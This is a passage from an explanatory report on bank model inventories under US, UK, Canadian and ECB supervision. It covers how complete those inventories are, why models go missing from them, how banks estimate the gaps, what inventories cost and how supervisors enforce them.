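Regulators elsewhere have moved the other way. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model risk principles as supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and they took effect on 17 May 2024. They cover all of a bank's models, whereas an earlier PRA statement covered only those used for stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession. SS1/23 applies only to UK-incorporated firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital.

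The PRA expects these firms to keep a comprehensive inventory. Each entry should describe the model's purpose, its intended and actual use, and the conditions under which it should perform acceptably. It should also record assumptions and limitations, validation findings, who is responsible for validation, and when they last validated the model. Firms must also assign every model to a risk tier based on its materiality and complexity, and make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

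The PRA's definition of a model is wider than either US version because it accepts outputs that are not numbers, so a language model that summarizes a loan application can qualify. A US bank with a UK subsidiary inside the PRA's scope could therefore have to list a system there that the US agencies' guidance leaves out. The PRA asked firms to consider how explainable a model is, and whether its data could introduce bias, when they judge its complexity, but it did not write separate rules for AI.

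Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The revision adds insurers to the banks and other deposit-takers already covered, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of models in use and those recently decommissioned, and to give each model a risk rating that determines how closely they control it. An appendix lists the information to record for each model, including its owner, risk rating, approved uses and limitations. Canada has kept much of what the US agencies removed in April.

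In the euro area, the European Central Bank's (ECB) guide to internal models covers a narrower group of models, the ones large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The ECB expects banks to keep an inventory that lets managers see how these models are used. Supervisors there have less need of the inventory to discover models, because a bank must get the ECB's permission before using one to calculate capital. EU law also requires permission for material changes and notification of lesser ones, so a bank cannot decide entirely by itself what counts as "material", whereas under the US guidance it could. In July 2025, the ECB revised the guide and added a section on machine learning, under which banks should make such models adequately explainable and justify their complexity by better performance.

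## How complete and accurate are banks' inventories?

Outsiders can't quantify how complete and accurate banks' inventories are, because the people who check them, mostly examiners, internal auditors and consultants, seldom publish what they find. Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns the Federal Reserve's lists of its own models. Its inspector general's office, which publishes its reports, found serious gaps in those lists in 2015 and again in 2022.

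### The Federal Reserve's own lists

The Federal Reserve depends on models much as banks do. It runs annual stress tests on the largest banks, and the results can limit their dividends. SR 11-7 applied to banks, but the director of the Federal Reserve's supervision division expected his own staff to follow it too.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015) covers the Board's stress-test models. The evaluators compared the model inventory with SR 11-7, interviewed staff, and read validation reports for about 16% of the main models, finishing in March 2015. They did not report any missing models, but they found that the inventory didn't clearly show what each model was for, when it had last changed, whether it was working properly, or when validators had checked it or would check it next. Staff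 had filled in the inputs and outputs for only some models.

The OIG blamed this partly on confusion about who kept the list. One group oversaw the model developers and another oversaw the validators. An official on the validators' side thought the developers' group had always kept the inventory alone, but a staff member in the developers' group thought the two groups had shared the job until that year. The developers' group had no written procedures for the inventory that could have settled the question. The validators also had several databases of their own, with useful facts such as the number of problems they had found in each model.

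The evaluators also found that developers sometimes changed a model after the yearly validation period had ended, which would make even a full entry inaccurate. Several validators said they couldn't check these changes before the Federal Reserve used the model, and some didn't know that their models had changed. The developers' group sent a log of late changes only after the models were in use. An entry with a September validation date could therefore describe a model slightly different from the one running in January.

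Seven years later, Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) covered two other families of models in the same division, which help examiners decide which banks need attention. The SABR models grade banks and their parent companies from A to F to flag emerging trouble. The BETR models rate a bank's risk in particular areas, such as credit or liquidity. A committee formed in December 2019 was responsible for an inventory of the division's most important supervisory models, except the stress-test models.

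The evaluators, who worked from July 2021 to September 2022, found two inventories. The committee gave them one that covered only SABR and BETR. The other, on the committee's intranet site, should have covered all the important models, but it left out every BETR model and nobody had updated it since October 2020. Neither showed whether a model was working properly, when it had last changed, or when its next validation was due.

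The OIG names nine risk areas that the BETR models covered. If each area had one model, which would be consistent with the total of 11 SABR and BETR models in use, the intranet list left out nine of the 11.

Committee members had compiled that list from different sources, depending on which models they had been involved with. All of them were volunteers with other main jobs, and the committee's charter didn't make any one person responsible for updating it. Validation had also fallen behind. Only two of the 11 models had received both the committee's review and independent validation, and seven had received neither. One interviewee told the evaluators that a comprehensive inventory would help staff schedule the missing validations.

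Michael Gibson, the division's director, received both reports. In 2015, managers replied that a project team had already found the same weaknesses in the stress-test inventory and was working on them. The OIG left stress-test models out of its 2022 evaluation, so it is unclear how well that work went, but the rest of the division had plainly not learned from it. After the second report, the division planned to merge the committee's lists and update them by early 2023.

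The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised a related problem in *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016), based on Federal Reserve documents, Federal Reserve staff, and officials at 19 banking institutions. GAO criticized the Federal Reserve for not managing the risk of its stress-test models as a system. For example, the Federal Reserve had not analysed how its modelling decisions affected the overall results. An inventory that shows which models feed others would help with that analysis but would not replace it. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations*, the Federal Reserve had not fully carried out the advice on stress tests by March 2020.

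It is hard to know how far these findings apply to banks. Large banks may well do better. When the Federal Reserve's validators compared themselves with the industry in 2014, they found that large banks generally had full-time validation staff, while their own reviewers worked part-time on validation. Examiners also ask to see banks' inventories. But a large bank has many more models than the 11 that the 2022 evaluators looked at, spread over businesses that may have little contact with each other. The Federal Reserve helped write the rules for inventories and still lost track of a short one, so knowing the rules is probably not enough to keep an inventory accurate.

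### What regulators and consultants report about banks

The OIG's 2015 report contains one clue about US banks. The Federal Reserve's validators reviewed how the stress-test programme was run and noted that banks with weaknesses like those they found had typically received a matter requiring attention, or a more urgent version of that notice. However, the review covered governance in general, including written policies and model testing, so it doesn't show how often examiners have criticized banks' inventories in particular. Because such notices are confidential, outsiders usually learn about a US bank's failings only when they lead to a public order.

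The UK's PRA has been a little more open. In *PS6/23* (2023), which introduced its model risk principles, it promised to review a sample of firms in the first year. It stated in its 2025/26 annual report that it had finished reviewing a first cohort and planned to complete the rest by the end of 2026. It discussed the findings with banks' chief risk officers in private meetings. Two of these, on 20 and 22 October 2025, dealt with AI and included 21 firms (PRA, 2025).

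The annual report doesn't give the number of firms in the first cohort or any results on inventories. In the PRA's 2025 and 2026 letters to chief executives, both titled *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, Gerken and Wallis (2025, 2026) told firms with shortcomings in model risk management to make fixing them a priority. So some firms probably fell short, but the letters don't show how many or whether their inventories were among the problems.

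The European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models, which ended in 2021, is less useful here than its name suggests because it covered capital models, which supervisors already know about. The main worry with an inventory is models that no supervisor has heard of.

KPMG's *PRA Model Risk Management Principles* (2023) lists "development of comprehensive model inventories" among the areas where many UK firms recognized that they still had work to do. The firms had compared themselves with the PRA's principles and drawn up plans that typically ran for two to three years. Oliver Wyman (2025) held a roundtable on 9 October 2025 with heads of model risk from 10 UK banks and building societies, and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed "structural gaps" in several areas, including inventory management. Grant Thornton's *Back-up service facilitation* warns that many inventories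 still rely on manual work, which makes incomplete data more likely.

These firms have inside knowledge of many banks, and their accounts are consistent with one another. But they also sell help with the problems they describe, and Grant Thornton recommends generative AI as part of the solution. None of the three gives a count of missing models or out-of-date entries. Banks can also tell consultants only about the gaps they know of.

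A lack of public criticism is therefore weak evidence that a bank's list is complete. It is unclear what share of models the lists contain, how old the typical entry is, or whether the lists improved much between 2011 and 2026. Regulators could answer some of these questions without naming any banks. If the PRA published how many firms it had reviewed and how many had inventories that were missing important models, outsiders would learn far more than they can from the letters.

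### Why models go missing

People sometimes disagree about what counts as a model. The PRA received 26 responses to the consultation on its principles. Several respondents asked why its definition was wider than the US one, and the PRA replied that it wanted to include, for example, AI that recommends products to customers. Several also worried about a passage on complex methods that follow fixed rules, which firms don't usually call models. The PRA gave electronic trading and anti-money-laundering systems as examples of such methods.

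The completeness of a bank's inventory depends on how "model" is defined. For example, a compliance team may leave out software that flags customers who deposit more than a set amount of cash in a week, because it believes the software is a rule rather than a model. If the regulator then widens its definition to cover such software, the inventory becomes less complete, even though neither the software nor the list has changed. Any claim that an inventory is "95% complete" therefore needs a stated definition. The Federal Reserve's committee had this problem too, and in 2022 it planned to review its own definition of an important supervisory model.

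Spreadsheets are hard to inventory because nobody needs permission to make one. An analyst might build a forecast of branch cash withdrawals for a single meeting. Her manager likes it and asks for it every month, and two years later the bank uses it to decide how much cash to order. She never set out to build a model, so she never had an obvious moment to report one. If she leaves, her successor may think of the file as part of the monthly routine.

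A bank may not know when a vendor adds or changes AI in its software. For instance, the bank might have bought a customer-service system in 2019 that only stored complaints. An update in 2025 adds a feature that predicts which customers will leave, but the bank's purchasing team reviewed the product six years earlier and has no reason to look again. The PRA acknowledged that vendors don't have to disclose proprietary details and that their documentation will usually be less detailed than a bank's own.

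Staff can also trust a vendor too much. In its 2015 evaluation, the OIG found that one validation team had decided not to check a vendor's model because the model was widely used, and had left this decision out of its report. The OIG recommended that the inventory show which models came from vendors or relied on vendors' models.

When a bank acquires another, the acquired bank may have its own model inventory or, sometimes, none. If the acquired bank defined a model more narrowly, the combined inventory would have gaps even if every entry were copied correctly. The two banks may also use different names for the same vendor model, which then appears twice. The PRA expects UK banking groups to apply its principles across the whole group, including overseas subsidiaries, so a bank can't leave the new business out.

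Even without a merger, different parts of a bank may keep separate lists. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* advises that certain loan-loss models be included in the main inventory "rather than logged separately as 'stress-test models'". The team that uses a separately listed model knows where to find it, but a validator who works from the main inventory won't schedule a check of it, and senior managers won't see it in their totals.

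Some models are older than the inventory. At the Federal Reserve, all seven supervisory models that had received neither review nor validation were in use before the oversight committee existed. The committee was waiting for developers to update these models before reviewing them, which is understandable but can leave the oldest models waiting the longest.

Finally, listing a model triggers a review that mostly benefits other people in the bank, so owners have little to gain from it. An owner who is unsure whether her spreadsheet counts as a model has a good reason to decide that it doesn't. This makes the disputes over definitions worse, because owners will tend to leave most of the doubtful cases off the inventory.

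Entries also go out of date for many of the same reasons. Some models recalibrate themselves automatically, and the PRA expects firms to watch for small changes that add up to a large, untested one. Each change seems too small to justify updating the inventory, so the entry can become inaccurate as the changes accumulate.

### How banks look for missing models

Until April 2026, US guidance made internal auditors responsible for checking whether a bank's model inventory was complete, but it didn't specify a method. There are three main ways to check.

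| Method | How it works | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' attestations | The head of each business unit signs a regular statement that the inventory includes all of the unit's models | Tools that the head doesn't regard as models; models with no clear owner; models that someone prefers not to report |
| Code and file scans | Software searches shared drives and code stores for signs of a model, such as statistical functions or large spreadsheets with macros | Systems that run on a vendor's computers; files on personal drives; anything in a format the scan doesn't recognize |
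| Tracing reports to their sources | Staff take a figure from a regulatory report and follow it back through every step that produced it | Models that don't feed any report, such as a chatbot or a tool for choosing whom to send advertisements |

Attestations take little effort, and owners can explain what a model is for, which no scan can do reliably. The wording of the question matters a lot. Asking "Which tools give your team an estimate, a forecast or a ranking?" is more likely to bring up a cash spreadsheet than asking "Have you reported all your models?", which invites a quick yes. Attestations work badly when each person vouches only for what they know, as happened with the Federal Reserve's intranet list.

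Scans don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they find far too many files that aren't models. A search for spreadsheets with complicated formulas could return 20,000 files, most of them expense claims and holiday rotas. Someone then has to sort them, and a tired reviewer will probably throw out some real models. A bank can narrow the search to files that staff open every month, but that would miss a model they use only for the annual budget.

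Tracing a reported figure back to its sources is slower but finds models that matter. Suppose an auditor starts with the loan losses that a bank reports to its regulator. The figure comes from the finance department's ledger, but before it was entered there, someone added 10% in a spreadsheet to allow for a weak housing market. The spreadsheet uses a loss forecast, which uses the mortgage formula, which uses a vendor's credit score. The auditor finds the forecast, the formula and the score in the inventory, but not the spreadsheet, which changed the reported figure more than any of the others did that year.

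Banks can also go through their payments to software suppliers and ask each supplier whether its product contains AI. This finds some of what the other methods miss, but not free tools, or AI features that a supplier forgets to mention.

### Estimating how many models are still missing

If a bank runs two separate searches for models, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many models neither search found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and count how many are marked.

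Suppose owners' attestations turn up 400 models and a code scan turns up 300, with 240 models on both lists. The attestations caught 240 of the scan's 300 models, or 80%. If the scan's models are a fair sample of all the bank's models, then the attestations caught about 80% of the total. Since they found 400, the total must be about 400 / 0.8 = 500. In general:

estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

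The estimated total is (400 × 300) / 240 = 500 models. Together the searches found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different models, since 240 were on both lists. So the combined list is about 460 / 500 = 92% complete, and around 40 models are still missing.

The overlap depends partly on which models the scan happened to find. With numbers of this size, the usual statistical margin puts the total between about 480 and 520 models, so the combined list is somewhere between 88% and 96% complete.

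Mistakes in matching the two lists can matter just as much. If 20 of the 240 shared models have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the bank will count 220 matches and 480 apparently distinct models. The estimated total rises to about 545 and completeness falls to 88%, even though the searches found the same models. The calculation is unreliable unless the lists use consistent identifiers.

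The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a model missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the other. If the bank also had 140 models inside vendors' products, the owners might not think of them as models, and the scan couldn't reach the vendors' computers. The searches would still find 400 and 300 models, with 240 in common, so the estimate would still be 500. But the bank would have 640 models, and its list would be 72% complete instead of 92%.

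The estimate can also overstate how complete an inventory is when every model has some chance of being found. Suppose another bank has 600 models, with 300 in formal systems that are easy to find and 300 in spreadsheets that are hard to find. Each search finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 270 + 90 = 360 models. Both searches find 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, or 243 + 27 = 270 models. The formula gives a total of (360 × 360) / 270 = 480. The searches found 450 different models, so the list looks 94% complete when it is actually 75% complete. The searches tend to find the same easy models, and this large overlap makes each search look more thorough than it is.

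The formula can also give too high a total. Telling the second team to concentrate on places that the first team skipped is a sensible way to find more models, but it makes the overlap small, so the formula overestimates how many remain.

A bank can correct for the difference between models that are easy and hard to find by estimating each group separately. In the example, the estimate is (270 × 270) / 243 = 300 for the formal systems and (90 × 90) / 27 = 300 for the spreadsheets, which add up to the true total of 600. Separate estimates for lending, trading and marketing would also help, and they would show which business has the most missing models. They can't help with the vendor models in the earlier example, because neither search found any of them.

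For those, the bank has to look much harder in a few places. It could pick ten business units at random, interview everyone in them, go through every product they use, and compare the results with the inventory. If the units had 50 models and the inventory contained 36 of them, it would be about 72% complete. With only 50 models, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the result should still make the bank doubt an estimate of 92%. It would also show which models were missing, which matters because one missing spreadsheet that adjusts the bank's reported loan losses could be much worse than fourteen missing marketing tools.

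## What does a model inventory cost a bank?

A bank with 175 models, the average in one survey, probably spends a few million dollars a year listing and validating them, mostly on validation. This estimate is rough because the prices in the calculation below are assumptions. The number of models and how often banks validate them come from surveys.

Regulators have published little about what a model inventory costs a bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) *Model risk management principles for banks* (2022), the consultation that led to the UK's current principles, includes a cost-benefit analysis with no figures. The PRA expected one-off and continuing costs, mainly at firms with no existing framework. It thought many firms already had parts of one because of rules on capital models or SR 11-7. It predicted better business decisions and perhaps milder financial crises. When the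 PRA issued the final principles in 2023, it said its changes since the consultation would reduce likely costs "in certain areas".

In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* letter summarizes what institutions said about the workload but gives no amounts. US trade associations were equally vague in June 2021 letters to regulators about systems that detect money laundering and sanctions breaches. The American Bankers Association (2021) called model risk management "expensive", and the Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents the country's leading banks, referred to "substantial costs".

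### How many models and validators banks have

The Risk Management Association (RMA), which has about 1,600 financial institutions as members, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found a mean of 175 models per inventory, split almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk (RMA, 2024). The biggest banks pull the mean up, so a typical bank in the survey probably had fewer.

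The consultancy Deloitte (2025) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and reported averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium ones and 365 at large ones. Deloitte's earlier *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* of 80 banks found about 90, 170 and 650. Large banks are unlikely to have retired nearly half their models between the two surveys, so Deloitte probably questioned different banks or drew the size groups differently.

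Deloitte also found that the counts had been stable since 2023, but they may miss growth in AI systems, which banks have started to keep on separate lists. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed mainly model risk staff and found that 59% of respondents recorded AI separately, up from 14% a year earlier. The counts also leave out models that banks know about but haven't listed. Only three-quarters of the banks in Deloitte's 2025 survey had at least 75% of their models in a formal inventory.

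*The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which covered 53 firms, found a median of two model developers for every validator. Respondents at banks with more than $250 billion in assets reported a mean of 115 people working on internal validation and said they needed 18 more.

Figures for how long a validation takes are much less reliable. *Model risk governance policy*, an anonymous web page that seems to repeat a consultancy's benchmark, gives one to 17 weeks at US banks and a few days to 30 weeks at European ones. It also gives 100 to 3,000 models per bank. These figures are unverified, and it is unclear whether the weeks measure staff time or elapsed time.

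### What the money pays for

A bank pays for the system that holds the list, for filling and updating the entries, for validation, and for any delay to the business.

The software is probably the smallest of these costs at a large bank. In RMA's 2023 report, 65% of firms used a software application for model risk, most often for the inventory. Only part of the software's price is a cost of the inventory, because it usually does other jobs too. In a Deloitte survey, 97% of banks used their tool's inventory function, and 65% also stored validation findings in it.

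RMA reported that the support teams that manage model inventories and related workflows were small, with fewer than three full-time employees at many firms. Those staff counts exclude the time other employees spend answering the teams' questions. ProSight found that 62% of institutions survey the whole enterprise every year to find new models and verify the inventory. If 300 managers each spent two hours responding, the survey would take about a third of one person's working year.

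Validation requires people who can rebuild or challenge someone else's mathematics. The American Bankers Association blamed the cost of validation on the small number of competing outside assessors, the length of reviews, the need for specialized analysts, and liability insurance for consultants' work. The number of entries in an inventory can also be a poor guide to how much validation a bank must do. One of the association's members counted a monitoring system with about 60 rules as one model, but examiners expected the bank to validate each rule.

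Members of the Bank Policy Institute reported spending significant resources documenting whether their sanctions software would catch unrealistic spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@", which seems hard to justify.

Delay is the hardest cost to measure. According to the American Bankers Association, examiners often wanted banks to run a new compliance system alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer. Several bankers said they postponed or abandoned changes when they were unsure whether the changes were material. But one regional bank said its validators caused no delay. These complaints also concern compliance systems, where delay matters more than usual because criminals change their methods and banks may need to update sanctions screening daily. Banks can usually take longer to change a mortgage formula.

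Suppose an update to a fraud detector would prevent $20,000 of losses a week, and the bank holds it back for ten weeks until validators finish. The delay costs $200,000, which could easily be more than the bank pays for the validation. If the validators caught an error that would have blocked thousands of honest customers' cards, the wait might still be worth it.

Not everyone who does this work thinks it costs too much. In 2021 the American Bankers Association asked the agencies to leave the guidance unchanged and add examples. The Bank Policy Institute later called for the repeal of SR 11-7, but according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed. Those executives run departments that the guidance helped to create, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

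Almost none of these complaints are about writing entries. Institutions told OSFI that some of them had hundreds of models and that validating them all would be onerous. They also asked for a narrower definition of a model, probably for the same reason. OSFI replied that only models that carry risk need to be on the inventory, and that those models are subject to full governance. An entry that may take an afternoon to write therefore also commits the bank to validation, monitoring and approvals.

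### A worked estimate

A simple formula for the yearly cost, leaving out delay, is:

yearly cost = F + N × u + the sum over risk tiers of (n / T) × v

F is the fixed cost of the system and its keeper. N is the total number of models, and u is the yearly cost of maintaining one entry. For each tier, n is the number of models, T is the number of years between validations, and v is the cost of one validation, so n/T is the number of validations per year.

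| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 175, a third in each tier | RMA (2024) |
| Years between validations | High risk 2, moderate 3, low 5 | RMA (2024); about half of banks gave each answer |
| Work per validation | High risk 10 weeks, moderate 5, low 2 | Assumption, inside the unverified US range |
| One week of a specialist's work | $5,000 | Assumption, including overheads; 46 working weeks a year |
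| Upkeep of one entry | Two days a year, or $2,000 | Assumption |
| Fixed cost | $350,000 a year | Assumption: one full-time keeper at $230,000 and software at $120,000 |

Each tier has about 58.3 models. Each year the bank validates 29.2 high-risk models at $50,000 each ($1.46 million), 19.4 moderate-risk models at $25,000 each ($0.49 million), and 11.7 low-risk models at $10,000 each ($0.12 million), for a total cost of about $2.06 million.

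On these assumptions, the list costs $700,000, half in fixed costs and half in upkeep. That is a quarter of the total of about $2.76 million, most of which goes to validation.

That result depends mainly on how long a validation takes. If every validation took one week, the bottom of the unverified US range, validation would cost $0.30 million a year, less than half as much as the list. The two costs would be equal if the average validation took about 2.3 weeks. Upkeep may also cost more than assumed, but the list would cost as much as the $2.06 million for validation only if each entry needed about two weeks of work a year.

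Staff numbers provide a partial check on the estimate, which implies about nine full-time validators for 175 models. At the same rate, the 115 validators at an average bank above $250 billion could handle about 2,250 models. Either the biggest US banks have thousands of models, which the anonymous benchmark suggests is possible, or their validators spend longer on each one than assumed in the table. Validators also spend some of their time on yearly reviews, which are lighter than validations. If a review took three days, reviewing all 175 models would add about $0.5 million a year.

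A bank starting from nothing would pay much more at first. Validating all 175 models once would cost about $5 million, not counting the work of finding the models and filling in the entries. This helps explain why Canadian institutions objected to a twelve-month deadline and asked for three years. OSFI gave them until May 2027, roughly a year and a half after it published the final guideline.

The next table varies the number of models and the time between validations, and keeps everything else the same. For the number of models, it uses Deloitte's averages for small and large banks, which fall on either side of RMA's mean.

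| Validation schedule | 58 models | 175 models | 365 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model every year | $2.11m | $5.66m | $11.42m |
| High risk every year, moderate every 3 years, low every 5 | $1.63m | $4.22m | $8.42m |
| High risk every 2 years, moderate every 3, low every 5 | $1.15m | $2.76m | $5.38m |
| As above, with no scheduled validation of low-risk models | $1.11m | $2.64m | $5.14m |

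The largest savings come from validating high-risk models less often, but errors in those models could do the most harm. A bank with 175 models saves $1.46 million a year by validating its high-risk models every two years instead of every year. Ending scheduled validation of low-risk models, as about 30% of institutions in ProSight's survey have done, saves only about $0.12 million a year, because those checks were already short and infrequent.

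The list accounts for about 40% of the cost at 58 models and 20% at 365, because the fixed cost is the same for both. The 40% figure is probably too high, since a small bank is more likely to keep its list in a spreadsheet and have someone with other duties maintain it.

### How banks reduce the cost

Risk tiers save money by making validation less frequent and less detailed. If the bank with 175 models gave every one the ten-week check every two years, it would spend about $4.4 million a year on validation instead of $2.06 million.

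Tiers also give model owners a new reason to understate risk. In the example, a high-risk model costs $25,000 a year to validate and a low-risk one costs $2,000. An owner whose budget pays for validation saves $23,000 a year if she persuades the bank to move her model from the high-risk tier to the low-risk one. The people who assign tiers therefore need the same independence as validators.

Banks also do lighter checks between validations. More than 90% of RMA's 2024 respondents formally reviewed their highest-risk models every year, and just over 80% did the same for their other models. Almost 90% had found issues through these reviews, and 68% said that a review sometimes led to an immediate validation. Deloitte suggests that automated monitoring can save more work by frequently updating banks on a model's quality without a manual check. Monitoring works best for something like the credit-card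 formula, where the bank eventually learns who defaulted. It works less well for money-laundering alerts because, as the Bank Policy Institute pointed out, banks are generally not told whether a report helped the police.

Banks can also reuse validation done by others. When a vendor sells the same model to 200 banks, one good independent validation could cover much of the mathematics, leaving each bank to test the model only on its own customers. Few vendors make this possible. In ProSight's survey, 48% of respondents said that at most a tenth of their model vendors conduct independent validation and provide evidence of it. Banks have little leverage, since 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk failings in the past three years.

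Reuse within a banking group is also limited. OSFI expects a subsidiary to rate a model from its parent on a standalone basis, because the model may matter much more to the subsidiary than to the parent.

Some savings come from avoiding duplicate checks. The American Bankers Association said that compliance staff, auditors and validators sometimes examined the same system separately, and asked the agencies to make clear that these teams could work together. It also suggested testing a new system on past data instead of running it beside the old one for months, which would reduce both delay and cost. Temporary exceptions can also reduce both. OSFI lets institutions allow limited uses before validation is complete, although it rejected a request for a general grace period after vendors update their models.

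### The burden on small banks

Small banks have complained that the cost is out of proportion to their size, and the evidence mostly supports them, though it is thin. RMA's 2023 report says, based on anecdotes, that smaller firms invest heavily in model risk management for their size. CSBS, the state supervisors' association, drew a similar conclusion from ten years of survey data, but about compliance in general.

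The most detailed complaints concern CECL (current expected credit losses), an accounting standard under which banks estimate the losses they expect over the life of their loans. In *Where community bank CECL costs actually come from*, Stein and Gullette (2026) argue that most of the continuing cost comes from defending the estimate, not from making it. They mention a 28-page document that updated one framework for adjusting the model's output, and an audit checklist with 125 questions. Both work for the American Bankers Association, which was lobbying to change how the standard works in practice. Their *CECL's true costs come into focus* (2026) cites a member survey in which 70% of community banks used outside vendors to manage the estimate or play a significant part in it. Neither article gives a cost in dollars.

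The OCC responded to the broader complaint on 6 October 2025 with Bulletin 2025-26, addressed to community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets). It said that its guidance did not require these banks to validate their models every year. The 2011 guidance had called it good practice to validate all models "at some fixed interval", and the OCC acknowledged that people had sometimes taken this to mean annually. Even some small, simple banks had fully validated their models every year. Others had set up in-house modelling teams in case something went wrong with a vendor's model, without considering whether their risks justified it.

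The OCC promised not to criticize a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, as long as the bank's choice was reasonable for its risks, and said it would tell its examiners this. In the table above, a bank with 58 models would cut its cost from $2.11 million to $1.15 million by switching from validating every model annually to the two-, three- and five-year schedule. Many community banks have fewer models and would save less, and a bank that had never validated annually would save nothing.

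The bulletin also can't remove the burden that outside auditors impose. Stein and Gullette wrote that bank examiners often took a proportionate approach to CECL models, while auditors kept asking for the kind of validation suited to a newly adopted model. A bank that followed the OCC's advice could still have to produce the same documents for its auditor.

The OCC's bulletin did not mention inventories, so the change applied to the more expensive part of the work and not to the list itself. The PRA had proposed a similar split for the smallest UK banks in its 2022 consultation. These banks would have defined, listed and tiered all their models, but applied the principles on development, validation and risk mitigation only to models that were both complex and material to business decisions. The PRA expected each bank to have few such models, or none. It then left these banks out of the final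 principles, so the UK has not yet tried this split.

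## How do supervisors enforce an inventory?

Supervisors enforce a model inventory mostly through private pressure. Under the 2011 guidance, no US regulator could fine a bank just for lacking one, because guidance isn't law. But an examiner could raise the missing inventory as a matter requiring attention, and the bank then had to fix it or risk a worse rating and perhaps a public order. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and FDIC have let their examiners issue these findings only for material financial risks or violations of law, so a gap in an inventory will seldom qualify by itself.

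### From examination to penalty

| Step | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Examiners | Nothing about the individual bank |
| Matter requiring attention | Examiners, under their agency's standard | Nothing |
| Rating | The agency, from the examiners' findings | Nothing |
| Informal agreement | The agency and the bank | Nothing |
| Written agreement or consent order | The agency, with the bank's consent | Usually the text |
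| Penalty | The agency | The amount and the grounds |

Examiners can ask a bank for its model inventory even if no rule requires one. Congress gave the agencies broad powers to inspect banks, so an examiner reviewing mortgage lending can ask which models the lenders use. According to GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest institutions it supervises. The FDIC examines the small banks it supervises every 12 or 18 months.

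An examiner who finds models missing from a bank's inventory has two main options, according to a final rule from the OCC and FDIC (Federal Register, 2026). The examiner can make a supervisory observation, which is an informal comment the bank is free to ignore, or issue a matter requiring attention, which goes to the bank's board and which the bank must correct.

Correcting a deficient inventory can be expensive even without a fine. The OCC noted that some banks hire consultants to respond to these findings and that top firms charge $300 to $1,200 an hour. A bank that bought 1,000 hours of help to rebuild its inventory would pay between $300,000 and $1.2 million. For comparison, by the earlier estimate, a bank with 175 models spends about $700,000 a year to maintain its inventory.

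Examiners have often kept a finding open after the bank fixed the problem, to see whether the fix lasted. The OCC and FDIC now consider this practice a distraction for boards. It made some sense for inventories, though, because a bank can complete an inventory in one large effort and then let it go out of date, as the Federal Reserve's committee did with its own.

The agencies also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 under the CAMELS system, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating is confidential, but a poor one raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and makes it harder to get a merger approved. A weak inventory would mainly affect the management component. Examiners can still use the facts behind an informal observation to support a rating, so a bank that ignores a comment about its inventory may get a worse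 one. Supervisors may also become less able to use ratings this way, because in May 2026 a council of the federal banking agencies proposed focusing the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances.

If a problem persists or is serious, the agency can take enforcement action. In its enforcement manual for the largest banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) distinguishes informal actions, such as a non-public memorandum of understanding, from formal ones, which are generally public. Matters requiring attention don't count as enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve has published its final orders since August 1989 and its written agreements since November 1990, so outsiders can read about these formal actions but not the earlier steps.

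The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a manual for its staff, lists unsafe or unsound practices among the grounds for action, along with violations of laws, regulations, final orders and written agreements. An agency can therefore make an inventory compulsory indirectly, by writing it into a consent order that the bank accepts as binding. If the bank then fails to keep the inventory, the agency can act on the violation of the order without having to show that the lapse was unsafe or unsound.

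Penalties depend on how badly the bank behaved. Congress set a maximum of $25,000 a day, which the agencies adjust for inflation, for a reckless practice that is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the bank a gain. A year of such conduct could cost about $9.1 million before the adjustment. The maximum is higher for a bank that knowingly engages in an unsafe practice and causes a substantial loss.

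### What public orders reveal

It is unclear how many public orders have named a model inventory. Agencies usually describe the failures in an order broadly, so it is hard to tell what role any single record played.

In 2024, the OCC alleged unsafe or unsound practices at City National Bank of Los Angeles, including "systemic deficiencies" in how the bank managed operational, compliance, investment and strategic risks (*Consent Order*, 2024). ABA Banking Journal's *Risk Control* (2024) reports that the bank paid $65 million over allegations of weak controls related to money laundering and fair lending. Banks use models in both areas, but these allegations are too broad to show whether examiners found a model missing from the bank's inventory. The 2013 orders against JPMorgan, which followed large trading losses, are a clearer case of supervisors taking action over a bank's models.

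Even if a full search of the agencies' databases turned up very few orders about inventories, the published orders wouldn't show why. Banks may have corrected their lists after a confidential finding, which would be a success for supervisors. Examiners may have cared more about other problems. Or the agencies may have used incomplete lists as evidence of poor management without mentioning them in the order.

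### Stress tests as a lever

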